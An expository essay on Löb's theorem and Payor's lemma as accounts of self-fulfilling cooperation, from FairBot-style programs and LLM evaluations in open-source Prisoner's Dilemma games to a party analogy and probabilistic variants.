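Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested language models on games between programs that can read each other's code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced informative class names, and 84.2% of the time after they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Newer models would probably do better.

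This shows that models can work out what code does without relying on names, but the task has no Löbian circle. The opponent always cooperates, so a model can predict the outcome by following the strategy's code round by round. FairBot against FairBot is hard because following the code leads to an endless chain, with each program checking the other.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Each pairing had ten independent runs of ten stages, with ten rounds per stage. Between stages, the agents could read their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The programs could also read each other's code while playing, but did so much less after the first stage. The agents settled on variants of Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

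Tit-for-Tat works because the game is repeated, so a player who defects can expect the opponent to defect in return. It needs no proof about the opponent, and it can't work in a one-shot game, where there is no previous move to copy. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that they didn't use formal verification. Their results are therefore evidence that models can read strategic code and write programs that cooperate, but not that the models reason in a Löbian way. A more direct test would be to have models predict the outcome of a one-shot game between two differently written FairBots, preferably disguised so that the models couldn't just recall the published answer.

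## A group that acts together because it expects to

The host's guest only had to work out whether they had an invitation, but whether people turn up often depends on who else is coming. Suppose three people are invited to a party that will be fun if all three go and miserable otherwise. (This example isn't Critch's.) Each follows the same rule: go if they can verify that all three are going, and otherwise stay home.

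Let E be "all three go". If E is provable, then by their rules all three guests go, which gives □E → E. Löb's theorem then gives E, so all three go even though none of them was willing to go first.

This argument requires "checks out" to obey the three rules from arithmetic, mean the same thing for all three guests, and cover the guests' own rules. If the guests keep their rules private, □E → E is true but none of them can deduce it, so E never checks out and they all stay home.

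Now let N be "all three stay home", and suppose each guest stays home if N is provable and otherwise goes. The same argument gives □N → N, and therefore N. Unlike the first three guests, these guests miss the party, even though going by default makes them seem keener. FairBot and CupodBot differ in the same way.

### Groups that lean both ways

Many real groups seem to follow both rules. If everyone expects a full party, they all go, and if everyone expects an empty one, they all stay home. But no consistent system can prove both □E → E and □N → N about the same group. Löb's theorem would prove E from the first and N from the second, and the guests can't all go and all stay home.

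Suppose the guests read through every possible proof in order, and go if they reach a proof of E first but stay home if they reach a proof of N first. To derive □E → E, the system would have to rule out an earlier proof of N, which the guests' rules don't do. Their choice may then depend on the order in which they read the proofs.

In November 2026, transhumanist_atom_understander's *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* objected that programs like FairBot defect by default, which in practice means choosing a proof length at which to give up. Programmers can instead have a program search for reasons to cooperate and reasons to defect at the same time, and act on whichever it finds first. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) described such a program, which cooperates with itself. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent provably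 cooperates, and defects if it finds a proof of "your defection is proved before my defection".

These two conditions are asymmetric, and they came from a brute-force computer search, with no rationale behind them. The program escapes the deadlock because of this asymmetry, which is missing when three guests have evenly balanced rules.

People's everyday expectation therefore can't be the □ in Löb's theorem. A group can be disposed to fulfil either of two expectations, and which one it forms will depend on things like last year's turnout or the weather, not on the theorem.

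### From a feeling to an action

After Critch published the bounded version of Löb's theorem in 2019, a couple of dozen people asked him whether it describes how humans naturally cooperate. He answered "probably sometimes" and distinguished two ways it might.

Cooperation is *functionally Löbian* if people cooperate because they anticipate cooperation, and so make the anticipation come true. Only the start and end of the process have to match the theorem. It is *procedurally Löbian* if the steps in between also resemble the proof. Critch illustrated this with his own feelings in a friendly group, writing □X for the further feeling that X "checks out":

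1. He wonders whether the group will do something cooperative together. Let c be the feeling that they will.
2. He notices a more tentative feeling, Ψ: if this feeling checks out, we'll all cooperate. He doesn't believe Ψ yet, but he is confident that this is its content, so Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → c).
3. There isn't much to Ψ apart from the anticipation of cooperation. If Ψ checks out, so does c (□Ψ → □c).
4. If c checks out, he'll feel part of a team and want to do his share, and he thinks the others work the same way (□c → c).
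5. Steps 3 and 4 give □Ψ → c, which is Ψ. The feeling now seems true to him.
6. Ψ therefore checks out, and c follows.

The weak point is step 4. If cooperation checks out for Critch, he has a reason to cooperate, but c is about everybody, so it has to check out for the others too. Critch implicitly assumes this when he imagines the whole group getting into a good mood in which they all expect cooperation, but his □ stands for one person's feelings.

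Critch guessed that about 40% of his own unreflective cooperation in groups is functionally Löbian, and about 10% is procedurally Löbian. He thought the figures might be higher for other people, because he is somewhat disagreeable. He had no systematic psychological studies to support these guesses, and he repeated the caveat from the party post that Löb's theorem isn't a theorem about humans.

Critch also gave examples of cooperation that isn't Löbian, in which people cooperate for reasons other than expecting others to cooperate. Alice feeds Bob because he is hungry, expecting nothing in return, and Bob later returns her lost wallet. A farm inspector drives her partner to work every morning because it's her job, and might continue even if she learned that he was under investigation for embezzlement. A player of Tit-for-Tat responds to what the opponent did in the last round.

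Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose Bob is being 5/10 nice to you, so you try 6/10, he responds with 7/10, and the two of you continue up to 10/10. You might each be rewarding the other's past behaviour, acting on the niceness you expect next, or both. The behaviour would look the same, so Critch's percentages rest on introspection. The 40% is believable, because self-fulfilling expectations are familiar from ordinary life. The 10% is harder to trust, because Critch had spent years with the proof and could easily read its steps into a vague good feeling.

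### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a related result that suits groups better. In Critch's English version, x is "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x is "the group verifies that it will cooperate". The group is *trustworthy* if □x → x, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. Payor's lemma is then:

> If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The premise is that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six lines.

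| Line | In English | In symbols | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the group cooperates, it's trustworthy. | x → (□x → x) | True whatever x and □x are |
| 2 | If the group verifiably cooperates, it's verifiably trustworthy. | □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1, necessitation and distributivity |
| 3 | If the group is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. | □(□x → x) → x | The premise |
| 4 | The group is trustworthy. | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3, chained together |
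| 5 | The group is verifiably trustworthy. | □(□x → x) | Necessitation, applied to Line 4 |
| 6 | The group cooperates. | x | Lines 3 and 5 |

Lines 4 to 6 work like the end of the party argument, where deducing a conditional also established its "if" part. But this proof doesn't use Ψ, because the premise about x already has the circular structure that Löb's proof gets from Ψ. It doesn't use internal necessitation either.

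Both omissions make the lemma easier to apply to people. Hardly anyone has a thought about whether that very thought checks out. Internal necessitation would require that whenever something checks out for a group, the fact that it checks out must also check out. But people are often sure of things without being able to say how they checked them. The group still needs ordinary necessitation, so it has to notice what it has just worked out.

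Critch used the lemma to prove that groups of programs cooperate, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* (2023). Take three programs, and let A, B and C be the statements that the first, second and third cooperate, with E = A∧B∧C. Each program has its own proof system, which must include PA, and □_A, □_B and □_C stand for provability in these systems. □_E X means that all three systems prove X. The theorem assumes:

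- ⊢ □_A(□_E E → E) → A
- ⊢ □_B(□_E E → E) → B
- ⊢ □_C(□_E E → E) → C

So each program cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy. Combining the three lines gives □_E(□_E E → E) → E, which is the premise of Payor's lemma with E in place of x, so by the lemma all three cooperate. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this argument, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

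The theorem also repairs step 4 of Critch's example, because □_E E requires every member to verify that everyone cooperates. In the party example, each guest would go if they could verify that "If all three of us verified that we're all going, we'd all go."

Another proof of the lemma, from a comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, uses possible worlds. Each world "sees" certain others, and □x is true in a world if x is true in every world it sees. Suppose the group fails to cooperate in some world. By the premise, it isn't verifiably trustworthy there, so that world sees a second one where cooperation is verified but doesn't happen. By the same reasoning, the second world sees a third where the group doesn't cooperate either. But cooperation is verified in the second world, so it must happen in every world the second one sees, including the third, which is a contradiction.

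*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) compares how deep such arguments go for two programs. With Payor's condition, the contradiction appears two worlds below the starting point, which roughly corresponds to "I imagine you imagining me". With FairBot's original condition, the contradiction appears four worlds below.

### One condition or two

In provability logic, Payor's condition, □(□x → x), is equivalent to the old one, □x, as *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out. Verified cooperation implies verified trustworthiness by Line 2, and Löb's theorem, stated inside the system, gives the converse. So a guest who goes if and only if the group is verifiably trustworthy behaves exactly like one who goes if and only if all three are verified to be going.

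The same holds for programs. FairBot cooperates if it can prove "you cooperate", and the Payorian version cooperates if it can prove "if I provably cooperate, you cooperate". The second turned out to be the original FairBot rather than a new kind, according to "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot", the July 2026 sequel to *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*.

The remaining benefit is a simpler method of proof. According to a comment under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, proving the equivalence requires Löb's theorem, but afterwards one can work out the result of a match without it. This helps anyone analysing programs in PA, though it doesn't make any new programs cooperate.

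For people, the equivalence may fail, since it depends on the rules that Payor's proof avoids. The two conditions are then different policies, and Payor's is more demanding to adopt because a guest who follows it agrees to attend on weaker evidence, verified trustworthiness instead of verified cooperation. The three guests at the start of this section didn't agree to that. If their "checks out" doesn't obey internal necessitation, they would have to change their rule before they could use Payor's lemma.

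### When the guests are only fairly sure

People rarely verify anything about each other with certainty. Suppose a claim checks out if it is at least 90% likely, and all three guests give E a probability of 10% and know this about one another. Under their original rule they stay home, as they expected. They can still be completely certain that they would all go *if* E checked out. If Löb's theorem applied, that certainty would imply E. Since they stay home, the theorem doesn't hold when checking out requires only 90% probability.

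The proof fails at distributivity. If A is 90% likely and "if A, then B" is 90% likely, B may be only 80% likely, which is below the threshold. The party argument combines two such claims in the proof of its Line 1.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* describes Löbian cooperation as very fragile, even between programs that deal only in proofs. Someone confident in both Peano arithmetic (PA) and PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent shouldn't care much which one they use, but that choice can decide whether two programs cooperate.

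Payor's proof looks sturdier. It uses distributivity only in Line 2, where the conditional is a tautology and therefore certain. If x is at least 90% likely, anything that x certainly implies is at least 90% likely too. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) proves a probabilistic version but warns that its assumptions might not be reasonable. One difficulty is that the probabilities have to cover sentences about those same probabilities. LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic version as something that might work.

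If it does, the three guests could use it, though for a strange reason. Suppose they switch to Payor's rule and again start at 10%. They are certain that E doesn't check out, so they are also certain that "if E checks out, we all go" is true by default. Under their rule, they then go *because* they're sure that nobody expects them all to. This can't happen in PA, since a consistent PA never proves that a sentence has no proof.

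A real guest who said "if we all expected to go, we'd go" would be making a stronger claim about what the others would do. With that meaning, Line 1 of Payor's proof is no longer a tautology. For example, three flatmates might all help with the washing-up tonight, even though each would leave it to the other two if they expected everyone to help. The flatmates cooperate without being trustworthy in the stronger sense.

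### Expecting the worst

Self-fulfilling expectations can also produce bad outcomes, as when guests stay home because they expect everyone to stay home. A commenter under *Comparing Payor & Löb* objected that "reliability", the post's name for □x → x, was too flattering, and proposed "hope for x" instead. If x is bad, bringing it about because you believe it will happen is "harmful fatalism". Suppose a prediction market gives a disaster a high probability, and people respond by doing the things that cause it. The prediction was correct, but they would have been better off resisting it.

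One way to resist a bad outcome x is to adopt □x → ¬x. For example, one of the three guests could resolve to go if there is a proof of N, the statement that everyone stays home. A consistent system then can't prove N, because a proof of N would lead to a proof that this guest goes, which contradicts N. But as the commenter noted, this only keeps people from believing the bad outcome. If all three stay home by default, N can still be true without a proof.

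The reply is that nobody has to adopt □x → x for every x. The commenter saw adopting it as a value judgement that people should make only when x is worth having. For a good x, acting on the belief isn't fatalism, because each member of a group controls only their own part and can reasonably want some assurance about the rest. The commenter compared Payor's lemma to an assurance contract, in which you pledge to pay for a project but are bound only if enough others pledge too. People find it easier to sign one than to donate outright, and if everyone signs, the project gets funded.

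The group still has to choose x. *Comparing Payor & Löb* suggests searching for the best x that Löb's theorem lets us make true, but it doesn't find a satisfactory counterpart for Payor's lemma. Critch's group strategy assumes that everyone already knows what "cooperate" means, which is a safe assumption when there is only one party on a given night. If there are two, the guests could adopt □x → x for either one but not both, and neither theorem helps them choose.
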